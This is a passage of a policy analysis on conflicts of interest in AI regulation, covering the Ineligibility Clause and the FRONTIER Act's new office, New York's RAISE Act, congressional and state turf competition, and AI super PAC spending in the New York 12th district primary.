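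Many politicians agreed that the clause was too weak. Between 1789 and 1850, members of Congress proposed more than 30 constitutional amendments to widen it. The U.S. Senate's *Select Committee Report on Amendment to Constitution*, which Senator Thomas Hart Benton presented in 1826, proposed barring members from any federal civil post until the end of the presidential term in which they had served.

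Benton's committee made two arguments that apply well to an AI agency. Defenders of the existing clause had assumed that one vacancy could influence only one member. The committee answered that the danger came from members pursuing an office, and many could pursue the same one. Others claimed that service in Congress made people better at executive jobs. The committee accepted this for cabinet secretaries and ambassadors, but not for the many posts in customs houses, land offices and the mail. The head of an AI safety office would probably be closer to the secretaries and ambassadors, because few people understand both the technology and the law.

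None of the amendments succeeded. According to the Harvard note, politicians who called for a wider ban while in opposition tended to appoint members of Congress once they had power. That is a reason to be careful with the same complaint today, because it may depend on which party hopes to fill the post.

### The Saxbe fix

Congress has found a way around the half of the clause that deals with pay. In 1973, President Nixon wanted Senator William Saxbe as attorney general, but the post's salary had risen in 1969, during Saxbe's term. Congress restored the earlier salary, and the Senate confirmed him. Robert Bork, then acting attorney general, had argued that a member who knows he will have to take the lower salary gains nothing from voting for the higher one.

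Government lawyers have disagreed about whether this "Saxbe fix" is valid. In 1987, when President Reagan was considering Senator Orrin Hatch for the Supreme Court, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that Bork had ignored the clause's plain language. The same office took the opposite view in 2009, after Congress had lowered the secretary of state's pay so that Hillary Clinton could take the post. It counted at least seven earlier uses since the Civil War.

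No court has settled the question. Opponents challenged the appointments of Justice Hugo Black in 1937 and Hillary Clinton in 2009, but both times the courts ruled that they lacked standing to sue. In practice, enforcing the clause therefore falls to the president, the Senate and the government's own lawyers.

The Saxbe fix, in which Congress reverses a pay rise for an existing office, does not work for a new office, because Congress can reverse the creation of an office only by abolishing it. A president who wanted to appoint a sitting member of Congress to a new AI agency that she had helped create would have to wait until her term ended or appoint her to an older office instead.

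### The office in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give the first head of the office it creates considerable power. Under the July text of the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), this official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and write the rules for licensing auditors. The under secretary could also raise the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* adds that the under secretary would see unredacted versions of companies' reports, and that the commerce secretary would have to consult the under secretary before suspending a model in an emergency. It calls the future officeholder "one of the most important figures in the world for frontier AI regulation."

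Despite these powers, the July bill created the office in a single line of its definitions section and let the commerce secretary alone choose the official. The LessWrong post criticises the bill for setting aside no money and giving the office no special power to hire experts. An earlier draft had authorised $100 million a year and relied on an existing Commerce Department body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Someone who hoped to run the new office would have had good reason to keep that money, but might also have welcomed the creation of a new post. Dropping the money and creating the office are weak evidence of the sponsors' motives, since ordinary bargaining over the bill could also explain both.

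On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version, according to Targeted News Service. The revised version would create an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. The confirmation process would let senators publicly question a nominee about any part she had played in creating the job.

The clause would apply to this office, and the length of the bar would depend on when the law passed. Terms in Congress begin and end on January 3. The table assumes that the office is created when the bill becomes law and that its pay does not rise.

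| Member | Law passes in December 2026 | Law passes in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| House member who leaves Congress in January 2027 | Barred until January 2027 | Never barred |
| House member who won re-election in 2026 | Barred until January 2027 | Barred until January 2029 |
| House member new to Congress in January 2027 | Never barred | Barred until January 2029 |
| Senator who won a term in 2022 | Barred until January 2029 | Barred until January 2029 |
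| Senator who won a term in 2024 | Barred until January 2031 | Barred until January 2031 |
| Senator who won re-election in 2026 | Barred until January 2027 | Barred until January 2033 |
| Senator new to Congress in January 2027 | Never barred | Barred until January 2033 |

A re-elected senator who had voted for the law would have to wait two weeks if the president signed it on December 20, 2026, but almost six years if the president signed it on January 4, 2027. Passage in December looked unlikely. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in September, and Trahan had yet to publish the full text of her revision when she released the summary. Still, the length of the bar only loosely follows a member's responsibility for the office. A House sponsor who left Congress in January 2027 could take the job as soon as the bill became law, while a new member who voted against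 it would have to wait two years.

Even the longer bar would have little effect on House members who hope to be appointed by the next president, a common route into government, because it would end on January 3, 2029, 17 days before that president takes office. It would not delay a Democrat who did not expect a job from President Trump but hoped for one from a Democratic successor. She could even win another House term in 2028 and resign to take the job, because the office would have been created before that term began. The bar would be a much greater obstacle for a Republican who hoped to run the office under Trump, and for senators of either party with years left to serve.

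Later pay rises would complicate these dates. If Congress created the office in December 2026 and raised its salary in January 2028, the clause would bar a House member serving at the time of the raise from being appointed to the office for the rest of her term. A Saxbe fix could probably remove that bar, because only the pay rise would have triggered it.

The date an office begins can also be disputed. The Heritage Foundation asks what happens if Congress authorises a post in one term and the president sets it up in the next. A law that names an official and gives the official duties, as the July bill does, seems to create the post at once. If a bill only allowed the commerce secretary to establish an office, the office could count as new in 2027 for a member who voted for it in 2026.

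### People the clause does not cover

The clause applies only to senators and representatives. A committee aide who drafts an AI bill could run the new agency as soon as it opens, although she may have had more say over the bill's details than most of the members who voted for it. So could a former member, a think tank scholar who had spent years calling for the agency, or a frontier developer's policy chief who had helped negotiate its powers. Once in office, the policy chief would still be subject to the rules on officials' financial interests.

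Members themselves can wait or take an older post. The second option matters because the clause covers new offices and higher pay but not greater power. Under the July bill, the commerce secretary could suspend a developer's model in an emergency. A member could vote for that power and then become commerce secretary, provided that the secretary's salary had not risen or Congress had lowered it again. If Congress instead gave the duties of a new AI office to an existing official, members could apparently take that official's job immediately. Creating a new post would therefore be an odd choice for sponsors who wanted to run the regulator.

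Existing posts can also attract opponents of regulation. A president who dislikes AI laws has many such posts to offer, and a member who hopes for one has a reason to vote the president's way. Benton's committee was concerned mainly with this kind of influence. Suppose one member votes to create an AI safety office and another votes to kill the bill. A year later, the president wants to appoint the first member to head the office and the second to be deputy secretary of commerce. If the deputy secretary's pay has not risen, the clause stops only the first appointment, even though both members might have voted with a job in mind.

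### New York's AI office and the state rules

New York has already created an office of this kind. The RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier developers, sets it up within the Department of Financial Services and funds it with fees on the developers. The office will enforce the law, write rules and publish an annual report on AI safety, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). The insurance publisher IRMI says large developers will have to file a disclosure statement with the office every two years, and that it can fine them $1,000 a day if they don't.

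New York's constitution has its own version of the Ineligibility Clause. The provision, in New York State Senate's *Members; qualifications; not to receive certain civil appointments; acceptance to vacate seat* (2014), covers offices created, or given higher pay, during the legislator's term. But it bars only appointments by the governor, the governor and senate together, the legislature, or a city government. The AI office reports to the superintendent of financial services. If the superintendent chooses its head, the provision as worded would not stop a legislator who wrote the act from taking the job.

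Even if the governor makes the appointment, the bar on appointing legislators may soon expire. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and its final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both dates fall within the two-year legislative term that ends in December 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. If the signing created the office, the legislators who passed the act become eligible to run it on the day it starts work. If the office is created only when the act takes effect, legislators elected in November 2026 would have to wait until 2029.

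New York used to be stricter. An earlier version of its constitution, quoted in Justice Hatch's opinion in an old New York case, barred legislators during their terms from any civil appointment by the governor, the legislature or a city, even to an existing office, and made such appointments void.

California still broadly bars its legislators from holding "any office or employment under the State other than an elective office" during the term for which voters chose them, according to Justia's *California Constitution*. The ban therefore covers posts that already existed and appointments made by a department head. It ends with the term, so a legislator whose bill created an office in the last month of her term would have only a short wait before she could hold it.

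Washington State bars its legislators from newly created offices. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Limitation on Members Holding Office in the State*, they can still take an office whose pay has risen, but must accept the old salary for the first term. This is essentially an automatic Saxbe fix, and it too is no help to someone who wants a new office.

### No known case in AI policy

No public record shows the author of an AI safety bill seeking or receiving a post in the office that the bill created. The sponsors give other reasons for their work. Trahan said in a statement on Capitol Releases that "Congress needs to act before the next major incident." The New York act's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, presented it as protecting the public from dangerous AI and from the companies' pursuit of profit. Bores ran for Congress in 2026, but a seat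 there is not a post under the act he wrote.

These legislators have at most a potential conflict of interest, in the OECD's sense. It would become an actual conflict if, for example, a sponsor began talking to a president's staff about running the office while she was still negotiating its powers. The public might not hear about such talks, because the STOCK Act requires members to report negotiations for private jobs but not for government posts. To remove the doubt, a sponsor could publicly promise to turn down the job for several years, though the promise would not be legally binding.

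## Committees, agencies and states competing for authority over AI

A legislator with no plans to leave Congress for an AI agency can still have an institutional interest in an AI law, because the law may give more power to a body she already belongs to. The Ineligibility Clause does not address this interest. A seat on a congressional committee is not a civil office, so a senator who proposes a committee on AI could chair it as soon as it is created.

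### How a body's interest becomes its members' interest

A committee chair has reason to defend her committee's jurisdiction even if nobody pays her to, because the subjects on which it handles bills determine which hearings she can call and which laws carry her name. *Turf Wars*, a 1997 book on Congress by the political scientist David King, describes how committees gain new subjects through precedent, since a committee that has handled the early bills on a subject tends to get the later ones too. A committee that gets the first major AI safety bill could therefore keep the subject for decades, which gives its members a reason to move early.

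An agency's staff have similar reasons to want money and independence for it. Former leaders may defend a body long after leaving, since its success is part of their record. Rishi Sunak announced what became Britain's AI Security Institute, so his reputation would benefit if the institute did well, even if no AI company had ever hired him. A former minister who abolished a regulator has a similar stake in showing that nobody needed it.

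### What agencies want

The economist William Niskanen gave the best-known answer in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that officials try to maximise their agency's budget because pay, prestige and power tend to grow with it. The agency knows what its work costs and the legislature does not, so the agency can offer a single take-it-or-leave-it package. The legislature accepts if the package is worth at least its price.

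Suppose an AI agency spends $6 million on each audit of a model. The first audit is worth $9.9 million to the public, and each further one is worth $200,000 less than the one before. A well-informed legislature would pay for 20 audits, because the 20th is worth $6.1 million and the 21st only $5.9 million, but the agency Niskanen describes would ask for 40.

| | 20 audits | 40 audits |
|---|---|---|
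| Value to the public | $160 million | $240 million |
| Agency's budget | $120 million | $240 million |
| Net benefit | $40 million | Nothing |

The agency doubles its budget, and the benefit to the public disappears. An agency like this would also have a reason to exaggerate the danger from AI, because frightened legislators would value each audit more. An agency meant to promote the AI industry would have the same reason to exaggerate AI's benefits.

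Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, objected in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that a bigger budget does little for the senior officials who would have to fight for it. Much of the money passes through to contractors or other public bodies, and colleagues who didn't help win it share the rest. He thought senior officials would prefer to run a small, expert unit close to ministers and leave routine work to others. If so, the leaders of an AI regulator might keep the policy team and contract out the audits.

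The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often care more about autonomy than money, and so avoid tasks that would bring in rivals or critics, or distract from the agency's main work. He cited J. Edgar Hoover, who kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for years. The AI Security Institute might face a similar choice, since the power to block model releases could enlarge it but make developers more reluctant to cooperate with its tests.

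If Wilson and Dunleavy are right, an agency will not automatically support a law that enlarges it, and an agency that turns down a new power may still be protecting its own interests.

### When legislators would rather give a subject away

Authority also exposes legislators to blame. The political scientist Morris Fiorina argued in 1982 that legislators may delegate decisions to an agency so that voters hold the agency responsible for the costs. If Congress decided how dangerous a model must be for its developer to have to withhold it, members would be accountable for any useful product the rule kept off the market and any accident it failed to prevent. If an agency made that decision, members could criticise the agency in both cases.

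Members of Congress have proposed delegating parts of AI policy before. In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led a bipartisan group that wanted a 20-member commission to study AI and how to regulate it, according to his office's *Bipartisan bill proposes blue-ribbon panel to address AI risks, regulations* (2023). News From The States' *U.S. Senate to examine AI’s wide-ranging impact, Schumer and Rounds say* reports that some senators at an early forum on AI called for a new federal agency. Fear of blame could explain these proposals, but so could a lack of expertise. Lieu, who has a degree in computer science, may have understood better than most how much his colleagues had to learn.

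The desire for power and the fear of blame could together explain almost any position after the fact, so testing the theory requires predicting which motive will be stronger. A reasonable guess is that legislators claim authority over a subject when they expect credit for it and delegate it when they expect complaints.

In November 2026, after the midterm elections gave Democrats control of the Senate, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote in a public letter that the party had "a two-year audition" to deliver on affordability, accountability and AI safety (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). If other senators also expected credit for AI safety, they would probably have wanted the subject for their own committees.

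### The proposals for a Senate committee on AI

No single Senate committee is responsible for AI. The Commerce Committee has a strong claim, but AI bills can also concern the courts, banks or the armed forces. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, formed a group with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young to work on AI outside the committees.

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group took care not to threaten the committees' authority. Rounds said the group was "not taking ownership," according to Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group looks to tackle AI legislation* (2023). Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* reported that Schumer expected each committee to advise on how AI affected its jurisdiction. In its 2024 report, the group wrote that it had aimed "to complement" the committees' usual work, because AI did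 not fall neatly within any one committee's jurisdiction.

In 2026, several Democrats asked for a more permanent body. Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Schumer and the Republican leader, John Thune, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could destroy humanity. Gallego wanted a bipartisan select committee from the start of the next Congress, with subpoena power and a duty to recommend laws, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. Keith (2026) reported on September 29, in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had also called for a select committee.

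Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer for the leadership on November 12 and made AI regulation central to his campaign, according to Popli's *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (2026). A week later, Hickenlooper asked both men to consider a select committee on AI. Senate Democrats were by then debating how to put guardrails on AI quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

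Van Hollen responded to Hickenlooper with a different plan, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). He proposed creating a joint committee that would include House members and having existing committees oversee AI companies more closely. Schumer's spokesperson told Newsweek that Schumer had been working for months with incoming Democratic committee chairs on an AI agenda.

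The table sets these positions beside the posts the senators held in 2026.

| Senator | Post | Position | Likely effect on the senator's own body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego | Member of Banking, Homeland Security and Veterans' Affairs | Select committee with subpoena power | His committees have less AI work to lose than Commerce |
| Luján | Member of Commerce | Select committee | Commerce could lose attention and influence |
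| Hickenlooper | Member of Commerce | Select committee that complements the others | Commerce could lose attention and influence |
| Van Hollen | Member of Appropriations, Banking, Budget and Foreign Relations | Joint committee, and more oversight by existing committees | His committees could gain oversight work, but the Senate would share the new body with the House |
| Schumer | Democratic leader | Comprehensive legislation, prepared with incoming chairs | Chairs keep their authority, and he keeps his role as coordinator |

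Select committees usually investigate and make recommendations, while the Senate's permanent committees send bills to the full chamber. Gallego does not propose in his press release to give the new committee control over bills, so the Commerce Committee could keep its formal authority. It might still lose witnesses, press coverage and some influence over the content of laws to the new committee.

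MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) reported that Democrats re-elected Schumer in a secret ballot on December 1. Lee's *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (2026) reported that twelve senators voted for Van Hollen. The contest was about much more than AI, so the result is poor evidence of what senators think about a new committee.

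### Which senators fit the prediction

Hickenlooper and Luján sit on Commerce but supported moving AI out of it, contrary to what we would expect if people favour giving power to their own body. In his letter, Hickenlooper promised that a select committee could "complement" the others, a word the 2024 working group also used. The promise suggests he expected colleagues to worry about their jurisdiction.

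Both men might have had more influence on a small new committee than on Commerce, where more senior members come first. That would be a personal interest, but Hickenlooper did not ask for a seat in his letter. He did appeal to his party's interest, arguing that the committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust. He was writing to two Democrats who wanted his vote, so this appeal was to be expected whatever his main reason.

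Gallego fits somewhat better because he did not sit on Commerce, and a select committee could have given him a role in AI policy. But his letter followed a public warning from a former Anthropic researcher, and it listed many matters for the committee to examine, including jobs, elections and energy. A senator outside Commerce might also notice more easily that AI had become too broad a subject for Commerce alone.

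Schumer fits the prediction most closely. A party leader relies on the support of committee chairs, and his approach left their authority intact. It was also a practical way to have bills ready in January, because a new committee would first have to find members and hire staff. If Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired Commerce in 2026, or his Democratic successor opposed a rival committee, that would also fit, but it would be weak evidence of motive, since a chair who sincerely thought the new committee wasteful would oppose it too.

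Van Hollen's proposed joint committee would share authority with the House. He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, a research body that served Congress until 1995. Both measures would strengthen Congress relative to the president. His campaign to become majority leader gave him a personal reason to emphasise a popular subject, but Giella reports that he had been a leading advocate of strict AI regulation over the past year, well before he entered the race.

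All five senators wanted the Senate to do more about AI, so they all fit the prediction if "their own body" means the Senate, but only some fit if it means a committee. A critic who can choose among the committee, the party and the chamber after hearing a proposal will nearly always find one that gains from it.

Expertise may also explain why some senators want their own committees to have more power over AI. Hickenlooper led a Commerce subcommittee that held a hearing on AI transparency in 2023, so he had direct experience of how the Senate handles the subject. Senators also tend to seek seats on committees that match their interests, so a senator's knowledge of AI could explain both her seat and her wish for that committee to have more power. It would be more informative to find experts who want to give the lead to a committee they do not sit on.

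### Congress and the states

Preemption makes this competition more consequential because it lets Congress take authority away from the states. In June 2026, six House members from both parties released a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but left states free to regulate how people use those models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

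A guide from the office of Lori Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, said the bill would, for example, override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. It said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though the bill itself did not distinguish this from preemption. The guide argued that federal standards would work better, and said state attorneys general could still enforce them.

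Three of the six sponsors had been state legislators: Jay Obernolte in California, Erin Houchin in Indiana and Suhas Subramanyam in Virginia. As the theory predicts, they wanted to move authority from state legislatures to Congress, where they now served. The evidence for the theory would be stronger if they had defended state authority over technology while in state office. They could equally have learned there how awkward it is for one state to regulate a national industry.

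Under the draft, Congress would give authority back after three years and leave enforcement partly to the states. It would have little reason to do either if it only wanted power, but the sponsors may have included these terms to win votes.

Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. If federal law required an audit every two years and New York wanted one every year, New York could require it under a federal floor but not under a federal ceiling. A federal legislator who cared only about safety could accept a floor, but one who wanted companies to face uniform rules, or wanted Congress to be in charge, would need a ceiling.

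Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, argued for leaving power with the states rather than with Congress, where he had served. He could still have an interest in that outcome. His group campaigned against a ban on state AI laws, with advertisements aimed at Trahan in Massachusetts, and an organisation that can win policy fights in the states has its own reason to keep them powerful.

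State officials have mostly defended state authority. In 2025, 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed a letter against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and 40 attorneys general also opposed it. Both groups fit the prediction that officials defend the authority of their own level of government. However, the signers were only about 3.5% of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators. The moratorium would also have blocked state laws without adding federal safety rules, so anyone who wanted AI regulation had a good reason to oppose it, wherever they worked.

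In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a moratorium on state AI regulation that Senator Ted Cruz had championed. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) describes the vote as nearly unanimous. Senators gave up little authority by defending the states' power to regulate AI, because Congress could still pass a national law later, and they had governors and voters at home to consider. Still, if a wish for federal control had been decisive, more than one senator would have voted to keep the moratorium.

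Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, later took a position between the two sides. In Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, he said that preemption made sense in the long term, but only on a condition. A senator who mainly wanted authority for Congress would have less reason to set a condition.

Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, supported the 2025 moratorium even though it could have stopped Colorado from enforcing an AI law that he had signed, with reservations, the year before. Institutional interest is a poor explanation for his position, because his office had authority to lose. Polis had founded internet companies before he entered politics, and that experience may have made him more sympathetic to firms that face different rules in every state.

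## Campaign money and outside funding for advocates of regulation

AI companies, investors and people worried about AI safety have begun to put a great deal of money into legislators' election campaigns. Supporters and opponents of regulation both accuse donors of buying politicians on the other side. Donations may change what a politician advocates, or donors may give to politicians who already agree with them. In both cases, supporters of an AI law receive money from people who want that law, so the donations alone cannot show which happened.

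### How to tell influence from selection

Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If a legislator opposed compulsory audits, benefited from $1 million of advertising by a group that wants them, and then changed her mind, the advertising would be a plausible cause. If she had already supported audits for years, the advertising could not be why she started, although it might discourage her from changing her mind later.

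Researchers also compare legislators with similar records, only some of whom received the money, because a serious accident or a shift in public opinion could change many legislators' positions at once. The best evidence comes from funding that starts or stops for reasons unrelated to a member's views, such as a donor's death.

Most research finds that contributions have little effect on votes in Congress. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies. In roughly three-quarters of cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect on votes or appeared to have the opposite of the effect donors wanted. Members' parties, beliefs and constituents explained far more of their voting.

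There is better evidence that money affects effort and access. Richard Hall and Frank Wayman found in *Buying Time* (1990) that contributions were associated with harder committee work by members who already sympathised with the donors. In a 2016 experiment, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a campaign group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when the request described the visitors as donors rather than just constituents. Michael Beckel of Issue One, which wants to reduce the influence of money in politics, makes the same argument about AI. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026), he says that such spending "helps shape who is at the table" when legislators write laws.

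Most of these studies concern direct contributions, which the law caps at a few thousand dollars per donor, rather than multimillion-dollar advertising campaigns by super PACs. They would also miss the effect of threatened spending. If 200 legislators were considering sponsoring AI bills and an attack on one sponsor persuaded 20 of the others not to, donors would have changed 20 positions without giving those legislators any money.

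### Who pays for each side

Two networks of super PACs do most of the spending on AI. The table draws on Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of a project that tracks technology companies' political money.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main policy aim | One federal framework that overrides stronger state rules | Stronger AI rules, with state laws left in force until federal ones are strong enough |
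| Committee for Democratic races | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Committee for Republican races | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Affiliated nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Leading the Future had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, almost all of it from four people, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each. News reports often describe the Brockmans' donations as OpenAI's money, but the company is not on Transformer's list of top donors.

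The AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" and that opponents of stronger regulation had already received vast sums, according to WYSU (2026).

Brad Carson, the former Oklahoma congressman who opposed federal preemption of state AI laws, runs Public First and leads its Democratic committee. He denies that the network is Anthropic's tool. He told Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*, that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic contributed. If so, Anthropic had supplied 40% of the first $50 million. Citation Needed calls the company the network's chief funder. The two descriptions could both be right if the other money came from many sources, but Public First Action is not required to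 name them.

Carson has a secondary interest in regulation because his job depends on donors who want it. He left Congress in January 2005, so he could hardly have cast votes there with this job in mind. He may have the job because of his views, and the same may be true of Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future and is a former aide to New York governor Andrew Cuomo.

The donors have interests too. Leading the Future's investors, like David Sacks's firm, could gain if one federal framework replaced state laws. Citation Needed reports that critics suggest Anthropic wants policies that would help its business. A law could help Anthropic if it already met the requirements and its rivals did not. Molly White, an independent researcher, told WYSU that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic."

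### The primary in New York's 12th district

The two networks fought their most expensive battle over Alex Bores, a Manhattan assemblymember and former engineer at the data company Palantir. Bores and Andrew Gounardes had sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Leading the Future launched two months later with more than $100 million in initial funding. Bores was running for an open congressional seat in a heavily Democratic district where the primary would effectively decide the winner.

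In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026), Bores recalls learning in a call on November 16, 2025 that he was a super PAC's main target. Three weeks later, the super PAC budgeted at least $10 million to oppose him. According to Bores, its founders had said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* reports that Bores and Gounardes had by then agreed to cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, to bring the act closer to California's law. Leading the Future had opposed the original bill but accepted the modified one. It continued to campaign against Bores, whose views it called extreme.

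Public First's network entered the race after Leading the Future's side had begun attacking Bores. By February 19, 2026, Leading the Future's side had spent $1.1 million against him, and Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First's network, was spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

Leading the Future then accused Bores of being the candidate AI money had bought. Vlasto said "Anthropic, its investors and the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, told Bores that Bores was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." Bores replied that AI donors had pledged $10 million to stop him because of his law, and that people who supported regulation had then united behind him. "This isn't one company versus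 another, this is one ideology versus another," he said.

Micah Lasher won on June 23 with 39% of the vote, about 5,000 votes ahead of Bores. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself, and no AI group had spent heavily to elect him. On election night he told the two big AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

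### How much the groups spent

Brown and colleagues put the spending against Bores at $7.6 million six days before the vote, and Rogelberg put it at $8 million three days after the vote. By December 1, election filings showed that Think Big had spent $8.16 million, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026).

Estimates of the spending for him range from about $13 million to $21 million. Brown and colleagues reported more than $10 million from groups partly funded by Anthropic, plus a $3.5 million pledge from Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic. After the vote, Rogelberg put the total at $19 million. Leading the Future claimed that five super PACs had spent $21 million.

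Much of the difference comes from how late the money arrived. The June 10 figures in the table come from each committee's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), the form on which groups report such spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

| Date of count in 2026 | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| February 19 | $1.1 million | $0.45 million |
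| Early June | $4.17 million | $3.01 million |
| June 10 | $6.47 million | $3.90 million |
| December 1, after all filings | $8.16 million | $15.03 million |

Jobs and Democracy PAC therefore reported about $11 million of its $15 million after June 10, less than two weeks before the vote. Among other groups backing Bores, You Can Push Back had spent $1.9 million and Dream NYC about $580,000 by early June, according to Transformer. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* (2026) lists another $370,000 from You Can Push Back and Guardrails Alliance in the final week before the vote. With Jobs and Democracy PAC's $15 million, the total is $17.9 million. That leaves out anything the smaller groups spent between early June and the final week, so Rogelberg's figure of $19 million is plausible and Leading the Future's $21 million looks somewhat high.

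The filings could contain double counting. Citation Needed lists six purchases by Jobs and Democracy PAC of exactly $294,142 each within three days, which could be instalments or repeated entries. But Transformer also reports that the committee spent $20.07 million in total through the end of September. The committee's reported spending on all other candidates comes to about $3.5 million, which leaves enough to cover $15 million for Bores.

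None of these figures shows how much Anthropic itself spent on Bores. Jobs and Democracy PAC received almost $19.5 million of its $20.7 million from other groups in the Public First network, whose money came from several donors. If Anthropic supplied 40% of that money, its share of the $15 million would be about $6 million, but nobody outside the network can check that estimate.

### Whether the money explains Bores's position

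Bores wrote the RAISE Act before Leading the Future existed and before Public First's network spent anything on him, so the 2026 spending cannot have caused him to support regulation. He might have expected some support when he wrote the bill, because he had worked in technology and knew people who worried about AI. City & State (2026) reported in February that only 16% of his campaign's donations came from Manhattan, and linked this to his ties with the technology industry and with effective altruism, a movement that includes many donors to AI safety. His spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, said he was raising money from ordinary Americans "wherever he can get it" because of the attacks.

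Employees of AI companies also gave to him directly. In early June, Transformer counted 56 contributions from Anthropic staff, worth $186,000, and 21 from OpenAI staff, worth $57,500, even though OpenAI's president was paying to defeat him. Daniel Ziegler, who worked at Anthropic, had given $290,000 of the $402,510 that Dream NYC raised by the end of March, according to Transformer. Ziegler and the others could have given to help their employer, or because people who worry about AI tend to work at Anthropic and to like politicians who share that worry.

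Lasher supported the same act without comparable help from safety donors, and after he won he promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. Carson said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way." The two Manhattan Democrats had very different AI funding but similar positions, which suggests that the funding was not needed to produce those positions. However, this is only one pair, and Lasher had his own rich supporter, former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who contributed $10 million.

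If either man would have supported regulation in Congress, both networks must have wanted something besides his vote. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly "a signal to other politicians." Leading the Future could show that it will attack politicians who regulate AI without the industry's input, and Public First that it will support them. Bores described the same threat and claimed that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in close races to avoid the subject.

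The race does not seem to have frightened many people away from supporting AI regulation. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. Calvin had an obvious reason to say the attacks had failed. But Axios also reported that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PACs and won his race. By November, several Democratic senators were competing to lead on AI safety. However, these examples would not include anyone who quietly decided not to sponsor a bill.

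It is hard to say how many votes the advertising moved. In March, each side gave Transformer a poll that seemed to show its own advertisements working, but the results differed starkly, according to the article *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Carson later called the defeat "tactical" in The Information. Bloomberg was also helping Lasher, so the money for and against Bores was more balanced than the AI groups' spending suggests.

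The networks' many victories elsewhere don't prove that they changed results either. According to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won their primaries, and two were still waiting for their elections. Every candidate Public First Action had supported, except Bores, had won. But Kovacevich pointed out that AI groups usually support incumbents, who nearly always win. A group can build an excellent record by backing likely winners, and may still gain better access to them afterwards.

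### What the law forbids

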